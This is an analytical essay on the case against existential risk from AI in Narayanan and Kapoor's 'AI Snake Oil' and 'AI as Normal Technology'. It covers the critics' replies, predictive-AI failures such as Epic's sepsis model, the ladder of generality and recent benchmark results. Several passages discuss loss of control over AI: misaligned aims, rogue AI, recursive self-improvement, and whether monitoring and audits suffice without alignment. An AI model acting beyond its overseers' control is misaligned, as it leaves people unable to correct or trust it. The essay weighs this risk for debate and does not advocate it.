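# AI Snake Oil's case against existential risk from artificial general intelligence

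## The book, its authors and the argument it answers

*AI Snake Oil* is a book for general readers about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Princeton University Press published it on 24 September 2024. Most of it is about products that companies were already selling. The fifth chapter is about the future, particularly the claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, which Narayanan and Kapoor think unlikely. They developed their case much further in a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025.

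Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was finishing a doctorate at Princeton when the university's engineering school interviewed the pair about the book. They also lead a team that evaluates AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Snake oil is American slang for a fake remedy. *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a page of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, applies the term to "AI applications that do not (and perhaps cannot) work". Their main examples are predictive AI systems, which forecast things like whether a defendant will miss a trial or a student will drop out, to inform decisions about them. They think much better of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for the law journal Jotwell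 in June 2026, called it "two books in one", an exposé of the predictive products and a "surprisingly bullish" account of the generative ones. He suspected the publisher's marketing department of choosing a title that fits only half of the book. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the technology works and will get better, and chapter 5 does not argue that AI is a fraud.

### Chapter 5 and the essay that followed

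Chapter 5 is part of a debate that intensified in 2023. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, prominent scientists and business leaders signed a call for a six-month pause in AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new agency to license AI models. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who recounts this history in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (2024), thought sceptics had taken longer to develop their case and called the chapter his favourite version of it.

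Chapter 5, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", runs from page 150 to page 178, about a tenth of the book. Chapter 4 is a history of the eighty years of work behind generative AI, and the authors draw on that kind of history again when they argue about what comes next. The sections of Chapter 5 are, in order, "What Do the Experts Think?", "The Ladder of Generality", "What's Next on the Ladder?", "Accelerating Progress?", "Rogue AI?", "A Global Ban on Powerful AI?", "A Better Approach: Defending against Specific Threats" and "Concluding Thoughts". The two sections on the ladder take up nine pages in total. "Rogue AI?" takes up about four, which is not much for the part of the subject that worries safety researchers most, and this is one reason to read the chapter together with the essay.

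The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor write that calling AI a normal technology does three things. It describes present AI, which they regard as a tool rather than something like a second species. It predicts that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future. And it prescribes treating AI as something people can and should keep under control, without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply a small impact. The essay's four parts cover the speed of change, the division of work between people and advanced AI, risks, and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a worldview and as their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

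The word "normal" has caused trouble. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but thought it would fail to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as exceptional. They also summarized their thesis, which is that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that the long process between the two gives companies, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene. They describe this as a very weak claim, almost a tautology.

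They are right that the claim is weak. It would hold even in a world where people deployed AI widely and then lost control of it. The case against existential risk depends on a much stronger statement later in the same guide: that people can control AI without first solving alignment (the problem of making a system's aims match those of its developers or users), and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

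With that guide, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that the older project dealt with AI's present and near-term effects and that the new one looks further ahead, so chapter 5 is the part of the first book that grew into the second project. They planned to finish a book based on the essay in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. On their index of essays in September 2026, they still introduced the original essay as the one they "are expanding into our next book". By September 2025, they had written a new preface and epilogue for the paperback of *AI Snake Oil*.

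### The argument for existential risk, in five premises

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its own future. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything; the essay calls the term "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most or all of the tasks that people do, though definitions differ. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one definition, a single system that can perform every economically valuable task, and argue that it sets a moving target. Automating a task lowers its price, people move to work that machines do not yet do, and the list of valuable tasks changes. This problem is real, but it affects only definitions tied to economic value. A definition based on the tasks people did in 2025 would set a fixed target.

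People who fear that AI will end in catastrophe put their argument in many ways. The version that the chapter and the essay between them answer has five premises:

1. General AI is a threshold, and developers will cross it.
2. AI will then improve itself, and fast.
3. Its effects will reach the rest of the world fast.
4. Greater capability will bring AI power over people.
5. The aims of such systems will not match ours, and people will be unable to control them.

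Narayanan and Kapoor object to each premise. They answer premise 1 with the ladder of generality, which describes computing history as a series of steps that each made it easier to apply a computer to a new task. "We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general,'" they write in a sentence of the chapter that Lee quotes. They reject the idea of a threshold, but they do not deny that systems will go on becoming more general.

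Narayanan and Kapoor respond to premise 2 under the heading "Accelerating Progress?". They point out that programmers have used software to build better software for decades, so AI that helps build AI continues an old trend. They add that beyond some point a system can improve only by learning from people and events in the real world, which takes time.

The chapter has no section devoted to Premise 3. The authors answer it in Part I of the essay, which separates inventing AI methods from making products and from diffusion, the social process by which use of a technology spreads. They find speed limits at each stage and expect the large effects to take decades.

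The chapter and the essay both dispute premise 4. In the chapter, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute humanity's power over nature more to its technology than to its brains, and infer that AI acting alone will be no more capable than people assisted by AI. Part II of the essay reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

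The remaining premise, premise 5, is the subject of "Rogue AI?" in the chapter and of much of Parts II and III of the essay. There the authors trust audits, monitoring and limits on what a system is allowed to access, and have very little trust in anyone's ability to give a machine the right aims.

The section on experts is about how much weight their opinions deserve, and the sections on a global ban and on specific threats are about what governments should do. These remaining sections of the chapter do not attack a premise.

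Premises 4 and 5 matter more to the conclusion than premises 2 and 3, which are about speed. A person could give up both premises about speed and still be afraid, because a slow rise of systems that people cannot control leads to the same outcome as a fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. In their guide they write that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. If they are right about diffusion but wrong about control, the danger will come later, and people will have more time to notice failures while they are small and do something about them.

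### The critics

The most detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came in 2025 from the AI Futures Project. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The scenario appeared two weeks before the essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor say was a coincidence. They credit the reply to Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote the scenario. It disputes six of the essay's theses: that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that some risks are "speculative" and deserve less attention, and that nobody needs to prepare for risks that are not immediate.

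The group says the biggest disagreement is over premise 2. As of 2025, it expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and emerge capable enough to make most of the essay's assurances irrelevant. The group does not hold the version of premise 1 that the ladder is meant to refute. Its model contains a very steep curve but no sudden jump, so a reader can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about gradual generality without having to reject the forecast. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to go through it point by point.

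Olivia Scharfman's essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) first appeared on her Substack and then, with small changes, on the forum LessWrong. She wrote it before seeing Alexander's reply and acknowledges that the two overlap a good deal. She adds newer examples, an argument that engineered pathogens are the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a comparison with the chess experts who were sure that no computer would beat the best human players.

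Scharfman also objects to the label "normal" itself. Ohm likes it because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the next decades will be unlike anything before them, which seems fair as a rule for arguing about new gadgets. Scharfman replies that, taken to its limit, the rule would mean no change could ever be greater than the ones people have already seen. She accepts that electricity took decades to reshape the economy, but doubts that AI is the same sort of thing. Neither side can settle this by pointing to past technologies, because they disagree about whether those are the right comparison.

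### What the authors do not claim

Princeton University Press advertises the book as explaining "why AI isn't an existential risk". The authors are more careful. In the chapter, as Lee quotes it, they call AGI a "serious long-term possibility" and add that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". In the essay, they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and say they do not know what comes after it.

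Many readers came round to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told these converts that they had probably misunderstood it, because its forecast of slow effects never depended on AI progress stalling. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against the forecast either. Test scores, which people in this debate cite most often, are therefore weak evidence of whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. More relevant evidence would show how people use AI and whether they can keep control of it.

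The essay leaves out military AI, with a short caveat that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large omission for an argument about the survival of humanity. The AI Futures Project lists the military, AI companies and the government as the three adopters that matter most to its own scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to be certain. They write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong, because the parts of their worldview are closely connected. In a footnote to the same guide, they say that being entirely wrong would become more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, repeatedly doing the research that produces more capable AI.

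## Predictive AI and generative AI

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against existential risk comes from their low opinion of predictive AI. Chapters 2 and 3 of *AI Snake Oil* cover predictive AI and chapter 4 covers generative AI, and they warn in the introduction against treating the two alike.

Predictive AI and generative AI differ in how people use them, not in their mathematics. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, so a chatbot is technically a predictor too. A system counts as predictive AI in the book's sense only when somebody acts on its forecast about a person. Mistakes in such forecasts can be harder to notice than mistakes in a chatbot's text, which the user can at least read. If a judge detains a defendant because a score predicts he would skip his trial, nobody ever learns whether he would have turned up.

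### The survey of predictive systems

Much of the research behind this half of the book is in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with two colleagues. The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and compiled 47 applications of predictive optimization, which the 2025 essay rounds to "about 50". They examined eight closely, including COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date, and others that scored job applicants, borrowers and Facebook users' risk of suicide. They found seven recurring flaws that better engineering could not easily fix, and concluded that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids them. In a newsletter post, *AI cannot predict the future*, they also offered a rubric of 27 questions that campaigners can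 put to a developer.

Only one of the seven flaws is the difficulty of predicting people's futures, and some of the others would remain even if a system predicted its target perfectly. A judge who sets a high bail because of a risk score may make the defendant more likely to reoffend. The health company Optum used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed, so people with poor access to doctors looked healthier than they were. Dutch officials relied on an algorithm and wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data. The parents had no way to contest the accusations, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal.

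These are good reasons to keep such systems out of courts and welfare offices, and they would also apply to a far more capable AI in the same job. But they have little bearing on whether that AI could take power. The flaw that matters for chapter 5 is the limit on prediction, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a hospital tool.

### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in the late 2010s that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

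*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, after hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. An alert is worth having for patients whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in time, and the model caught only 183 of these patients.

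Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure to information from the future leaking into the model's inputs. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the model could score well in testing by detecting a suspicion the doctor already had. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, identifies a related fault in the outcome that Epic trained the model to predict. He explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. He adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

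A later evaluation shows how much the timing of predictions matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from every stage of a patient's stay. The 2021 team excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in and got 63%. The two studies covered different patients, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a leak would produce a gap in this direction.

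The tool failed badly, but that is weak evidence that sepsis cannot be predicted, because Epic later rebuilt it and the new version performed better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms remain a serious problem. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the encounters that the new model flagged involved sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case occurring in the next 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether patients lived longer.

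Epic's original model was a penalized logistic regression, which is about as simple as such models get, and the better replacement combines many decision trees and is more complex. This also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that errors like Epic's are hard to catch in complex models. The errors came from bad data and bad labels. *Against Predictive Optimization* treats the case as an example of the limits to prediction, but careless construction explains it better.

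### The Fragile Families Challenge

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment whose organizers tried to give prediction every advantage. The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large American cities and surveys them, their parents and their teachers in detail. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes for the families, including the children's school grades and whether the family was evicted. The teams trained their models on some families, and the organizers scored the models on others whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

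To predict grades at age 15, teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age 9, and 2,121 children to learn from. The best model had an R-squared of 0.19, which means its squared error was about a fifth lower than that of guessing the average grade for everybody. Scores for the other outcomes were also low, but they are harder to compare with one another because, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, some of the events were much rarer than others. In the training data, 21% of families had a layoff and 6% an eviction.

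To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A girl they call Bella lost her father after the last survey. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during that one term he did his lessons in the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

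### Irreducible error

Statisticians divide forecast error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error exists because people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Learning error is the extra error a model makes when it fails to find the best forecast for such people.

Suppose a survey asks nine-year-olds a single question and 100 of them give the same answer. Six years later, half of these children have a grade average of 3.5 and the other half 2.5. A model given only the survey answer has to make the same forecast for all 100. The best forecast is 3.0, which is off by 0.5 for every child and gives an average squared error of 0.25. A worse model might forecast 2.8, which is off by 0.7 for half of the children and 0.3 for the rest, and gives an average squared error of 0.29. The additional 0.04 is learning error (the square of the 0.2 between 2.8 and 3.0),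 which more data or a better algorithm could remove, but the 0.25 would remain as long as the survey answer is the model's only input.

If the survey also asked whether an adult outside the family helps the child get to school, and the answer happened to separate the two halves exactly, the irreducible error would fall to zero. The word "irreducible" is therefore a little misleading, because the error is fixed only for a given set of information. Lundberg and colleagues say this explicitly. They describe a girl, Lola, who beat her predicted grades with the help of an elderly neighbour and her grandparents, and a survey could have asked about such people. But Bella's loss came after the surveys had ended, and no question put to a nine-year-old would have revealed it.

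In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define irreducible error as error due to "the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", meaning that chance is built into the phenomenon itself. The Fragile Families result does not establish this stronger idea. A low score shows only that these teams could not predict these outcomes from these surveys. Perhaps someone who knew Charles's family well when he was 14 would have foreseen the trouble.

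Some of the remaining error could also be learning error. Even if all 12,942 answers were yes or no, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so 2,121 children are far too few to learn from. Good background knowledge could make up for the shortage of cases, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about the course of a life, and they doubt that anyone ever will. They do not estimate how much of the error is learning error and how much is irreducible. This gap is important for the argument about superintelligence, because a much more capable system could reduce learning error but could reduce irreducible error only by getting more information.

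### What carries over to the argument about extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about generative AI are mostly about a technology that works. The section headings of chapter 4 cover the unpaid use of artists' work, deepfakes and fraud, and how easily image classification software can be used for surveillance. One heading, "Automating Bullshit", refers to chatbots' tendency to produce fluent text whether or not it is true. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that existing systems benefit professionals in many occupations, though they describe the benefit as typically modest. They also list embarrassing lapses in testing, including one in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

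Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase without limit, so they do not have to retreat each time a better model appears, as critics who think generative AI is all hype do. But they need a reason other than weak capabilities to think that a very capable AI would not gain power over people. One of their reasons comes from the chapters on predictive AI, which argue that greater capability does not help with some outcomes because chance decides them. They apply this to forecasting world events and to persuading people to act against their own interests, where they think skilled humans are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level.

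The same group also calls the evidence out of date. It argues that recidivism scores and sepsis predictors were central to the debate in the 2010s because they were among the few AI tools that looked useful then. They were linear formulas that hospitals and courts had to buy and install. Doctors now simply ask a chatbot, the group says, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group was disputing the essay's claim that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but its argument is also a problem for the book, because chapters 2 and 3 rely on the same kind of tools.

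"Relic" goes too far as a description of hospitals, since Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using its new sepsis model by August 2025. But it seems right to me to concede that the failure of Epic's earlier model, a regression with faulty labels, is almost no evidence about language models.

The objection does not remove the limit on prediction, because that limit does not depend on the type of model. The error in any forecast, including a human one, can be divided into irreducible error and learning error. A language model given the same survey answers as the Fragile Families teams would still be limited by the spread of outcomes among children who gave identical answers. It might come closer to the best possible forecast, but it could not predict the death of Bella's father from those answers.

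This surviving point is too narrow to support the case against existential risk on its own. It counts against one picture of superintelligence, in which the machine works out years in advance what each person will do and arranges events accordingly. A dangerous system could instead act, see what happened and adjust, as people do when they carry out plans in an uncertain world, and Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier over very short periods. The system could also work with averages, since they also note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary a great deal. A fraudster who writes to a million people needs to know roughly how many will reply, not which ones. Some targets also involve very little chance, such as a software flaw that is there every time an attacker tries it.

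The people in charge of AI also have trouble predicting how it will perform. Epic misjudged its sepsis model in its own tests, and hundreds of hospitals used the model before independent researchers published its failure. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim this as a success for outside audits, since Epic stopped selling the original version after the 2021 study and the press coverage that followed. But the correction was slow, and according to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the old model in August 2025.

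## The ladder of generality

The limits on prediction don't determine how capable AI will become at other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor address that question with the ladder of generality, their answer to premise 1, which treats general AI as a threshold.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define a step up the ladder as one that reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task and increases the number of tasks that can be done with a given amount of effort. If all tasks were alike, these two measures would be equivalent. At 10 hours of programming per task, 100 hours is enough for 10 tasks, and at 5 hours per task it is enough for 20. But tasks differ, and a new rung can also make possible tasks that no amount of effort could achieve before. For example, nobody ever wrote rules by hand that recognized faces reliably, but machine learning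 made the task possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that higher rungs save effort only for some tasks. Translation is one, because large language models have made translation apps almost trivial to build. Games are another. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, with little more than the rules and enough computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor do not see the same fall in effort in work like driving, where errors can have serious consequences and developers cannot easily simulate the world.

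The ladder describes progress in AI methods, not how quickly people adopt them. In his Jotwell review, Ohm uses it as a metaphor for the slow, messy spread of technology through society, but Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument about that spread separately.

### Sorting emails at every rung

Lee's Understanding AI review describes four steps: single-purpose devices, general-purpose computers, machine learning and pretrained language models. Stored programs, deep learning and instruction tuning also meet the definition, which makes seven rungs. To see how they differ, suppose a shop wants to sort customer messages into billing, delivery, returns and everything else.

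The earliest computing devices did one thing. Herman Hollerith's tabulating machines counted the 1890 American census from cards on which clerks had punched each person's details. To count its letters by topic this way, the shop would need a special machine and a clerk to read every letter and punch a code for its topic.

Programmable computers removed the need for a new machine for each task. Operators of ENIAC, completed in Philadelphia in 1945, prepared it for a new problem by setting switches and plugging in cables, which could take days. In principle, the shop could now use the same computer for its letters and its payroll, but somebody would have to work out a rule for each and wire it in.

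From 1948, computers could hold a program in memory alongside the data, so changing jobs meant loading a different program. The shop now supplies written rules, such as sending any message with the word "refund" to returns. When a customer writes "you refunded me twice", which is about billing, the programmer adds an exception. The list of exceptions keeps growing because customers keep finding new ways to say things.

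With machine learning, the shop supplies examples instead of rules. Staff sort a few thousand old emails by hand, and a simple program gives every word a weight for every topic. To sort a new email, the program adds up the weights of its words and picks the topic with the highest total. If "late" has a weight of 1 for delivery and 0.2 for billing, and "invoice" has 0.1 for delivery and 2 for billing, an email that contains each word once scores 1.1 for delivery and 2.2 for billing, so it goes to billing. Training means adjusting the weights until the program sorts the old emails almost as the staff did. Someone still has to decide that word counts are the right thing to look at, and often they aren't. "My invoice arrived but my parcel did not" and "my parcel arrived but my invoice did not" contain the same words but belong in different piles.

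With deep learning, the shop doesn't have to make that decision. A neural network with many layers takes in the words in order and develops its own way of representing them during training, so it can learn to tell those two sentences apart. The shop still has to supply labelled emails, usually more of them, and enough computing power for the training. The resulting network only sorts this shop's emails.

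A pretrained model has already learned from an enormous body of text, so the shop can adapt it with perhaps a few hundred labelled emails. If the model is large enough, the shop can skip this training and type in a handful of emails with their topics, followed by the new email, and the model will continue the pattern by giving the new email's topic. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its input while its weights stay the same.

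Instruction tuning is further training on people's requests and good responses to them. ChatGPT made instruction-tuned models famous in 2022. The shop now writes one sentence that names the four topics and asks the model to sort the emails. To add a fifth topic, it changes the sentence.

Moving up the ladder reduces only the effort the shop itself puts into each additional task. Total effort may well have risen, because developers spend huge sums on training a model, which they can do only because millions of users share the cost. At every rung, the shop still has to decide what the topics are, connect the mailbox and check that the sorting is right.

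### What Narayanan and Kapoor conclude

On this history, no line separates general AI from other technology. A stored-program computer was more general than Hollerith's tabulators, and a language model is more general than a network that sorts one shop's emails. Narayanan and Kapoor write of "a gradual increase in generality", by which they mean that no step so far has been different in kind from the ones before.

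Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody knows which of today's thousands of innovations will be the next rung, or how many rungs remain. What looks like one step may be several. People often tell them that AGI needs only more scale, agents that can do any kind of task, or sample-efficient learning, the ability to learn from few examples as people do. They answer that there may be no single algorithm that provides sample-efficient learning everywhere. In-context learning is already sample-efficient, as the shop's handful of emails shows, but it works only for a limited set of tasks.

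If nobody knows how many rungs are left, we can't assume there are many. This uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with the judgement in *AI Snake Oil* that we are "not very high up on the ladder yet". The judgement makes sense only as a comparison between AI and what people can do, and that comparison has changed a great deal since 2024.

They also warn that the next rung tends to look like the final one. In 1956, the organizers of a workshop at Dartmouth College hoped to make significant progress towards what we now call AGI with a "2-month, 10-man" effort. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the pioneers thought AI needed two things, which we would now call hardware and software. They had built programmable machines, so the goal seemed close. *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, a book extract on Macmillan's website, gives another reason for their confidence. Alan Turing, John von Neumann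 and others saw strong analogies between computers and the brain, and it seemed obvious to them that a program could reproduce human intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare tests of machine intelligence to false summits, peaks that hide a higher one until climbers reach them. For decades, researchers treated the Turing test as the summit of their field. A machine passes it if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and researchers assumed that any machine able to do that could also automate all sorts of complex work. Large language models can arguably pass the test but only weakly meet those expectations. So researchers choose a harder goal, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Narayanan and Kapoor think we should expect goals to change in this way, because it is hard to design a meaningful test for abilities well beyond those of current systems.

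The comparison is fair to the researchers, but it does not show how far they are from AGI. A climber who has mistaken five ridges for the summit is still much higher than when she started. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that one more breakthrough will be enough, but a weak reason to think that AGI is decades away.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor move from how AI progresses to the effects of that progress. OpenAI had just released o3, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) to search the web and use other tools while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called o3 a "jagged AGI".

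Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this is crazy. They ask the reader to imagine a future system with the same architecture as o3 but far more competence, which always finds the right web page and runs whatever code it needs. Language models are mediocre chess players at best, but this system would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not acquire a new skill from experience without retraining. If it worked out, with a user's help, how to use a software library released after its training, its weights would not change, and the next user would have to give it the same help.

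The authors contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. The explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly changed world politics. They argue that AGI has neither property, partly because of how it is defined, and they divide the available definitions into three kinds.

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is based on impact, requiring systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world, not a property of a system that anyone could test in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's internals, such as whether it really understands causes, are hard to apply because those internals are hard to observe. That leaves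 behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores, and developers can raise those without making a system useful. So a company's announcement that it has built AGI, which it may have strong financial reasons to make, gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

This is persuasive about the term. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that there is no point in AI's development at which people can no longer stay in control. The ladder does not support that claim, which depends on their distinction between capability and power, so the worry about control would remain even if premise 1 were entirely false.

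They also concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring "some discontinuities in impact", so they think governments should have early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this possible threshold, since AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would therefore drop the term. She asks people who expect a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research.

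### A smooth climb can still be dangerous

Premise 1 can be restated without a threshold, as the claim that AI systems will keep becoming more general until they can do most of what people do. The AI Futures Project already sees it this way. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as a forecast of a continuous path to AGI, or something much like it, over the next few decades. If that interpretation is right, he and his critics disagree about when AI will get there and who will be in control, but hardly about whether it will get there.

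Gradual causes can also have abrupt effects. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and each patient infects 0.9 others on average, the fiftieth round of infection will have less than one case. If each infects 1.1 others, it will have more than 11,000. The virus doesn't have to change abruptly to go from 0.9 to 1.1, but the difference decides whether there is an epidemic. AI that does AI research is the obvious candidate for such an effect, and it is the one Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for.

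The ladder also doesn't show how fast progress is, since progress in steps can still be rapid. More than 120 years separate Hollerith's tabulators from the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012. Pretrained language models took off around 2018 and ChatGPT followed in 2022, so the top three rungs fit into about a decade. Part of this acceleration may be an illusion, because people divide recent history more finely than distant history.

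Narayanan argues for a speed limit on different grounds in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. He says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that the learning will often have to happen inside real organizations doing real tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, asks him whether this could change with better transfer learning, which applies what a system learned in a field with plentiful data to one where data are scarce. The question is a good one because transfer is what made pretrained models a rung on Narayanan's own ladder. The shop needed hundreds of labelled emails instead of thousands because the model had already learned from other people's text. If the next rung improves transfer further, systems will need to learn even less on the job.

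More fundamentally, the effort needed to program a task is a poor measure of danger. Software that launches missiles could consist entirely of handwritten rules, well down the ladder, and kill millions of people through a mistake. A chatbot near the top that can only exchange text with its user is much less of a threat. Moving up the ladder also reduces the effort needed for harmful tasks, so a fraudster can get his letters written with one sentence, just as the shop gets its emails sorted. And because the ladder measures only the effort people put in, it leaves out anything a system does that nobody asked for, which is the main concern of people who worry about losing control.

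### How high up the ladder in 2026

The judgement that we are not very high up the ladder dates from 2024, and systems have changed a lot since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of its tasks involve software. "Time Horizon 1.1", from January 2026, put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

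This comes close to the ladder's second measure, how much a person can get done with a given effort, since the person still only has to describe the task. The horizon has grown at least 250-fold since GPT-4. It is a weaker measure of breadth, because software is only one field. A model that fails half the time also leaves someone with a lot of checking to do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. On 3 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models. Even that figure weakens the objection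 that models cannot learn on the fly, because Astra had to work out each environment as it went along. But another objection in the May 2025 essay is that models do not keep what they learn, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not address that.

AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!").

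Narayanan and Kapoor could call Tier 4 another false summit, and they come close to predicting this in their essay. But they could say the same of any test AI passes. If every such test turns out to have been the wrong one, no score could ever show that AI is high up the ladder.

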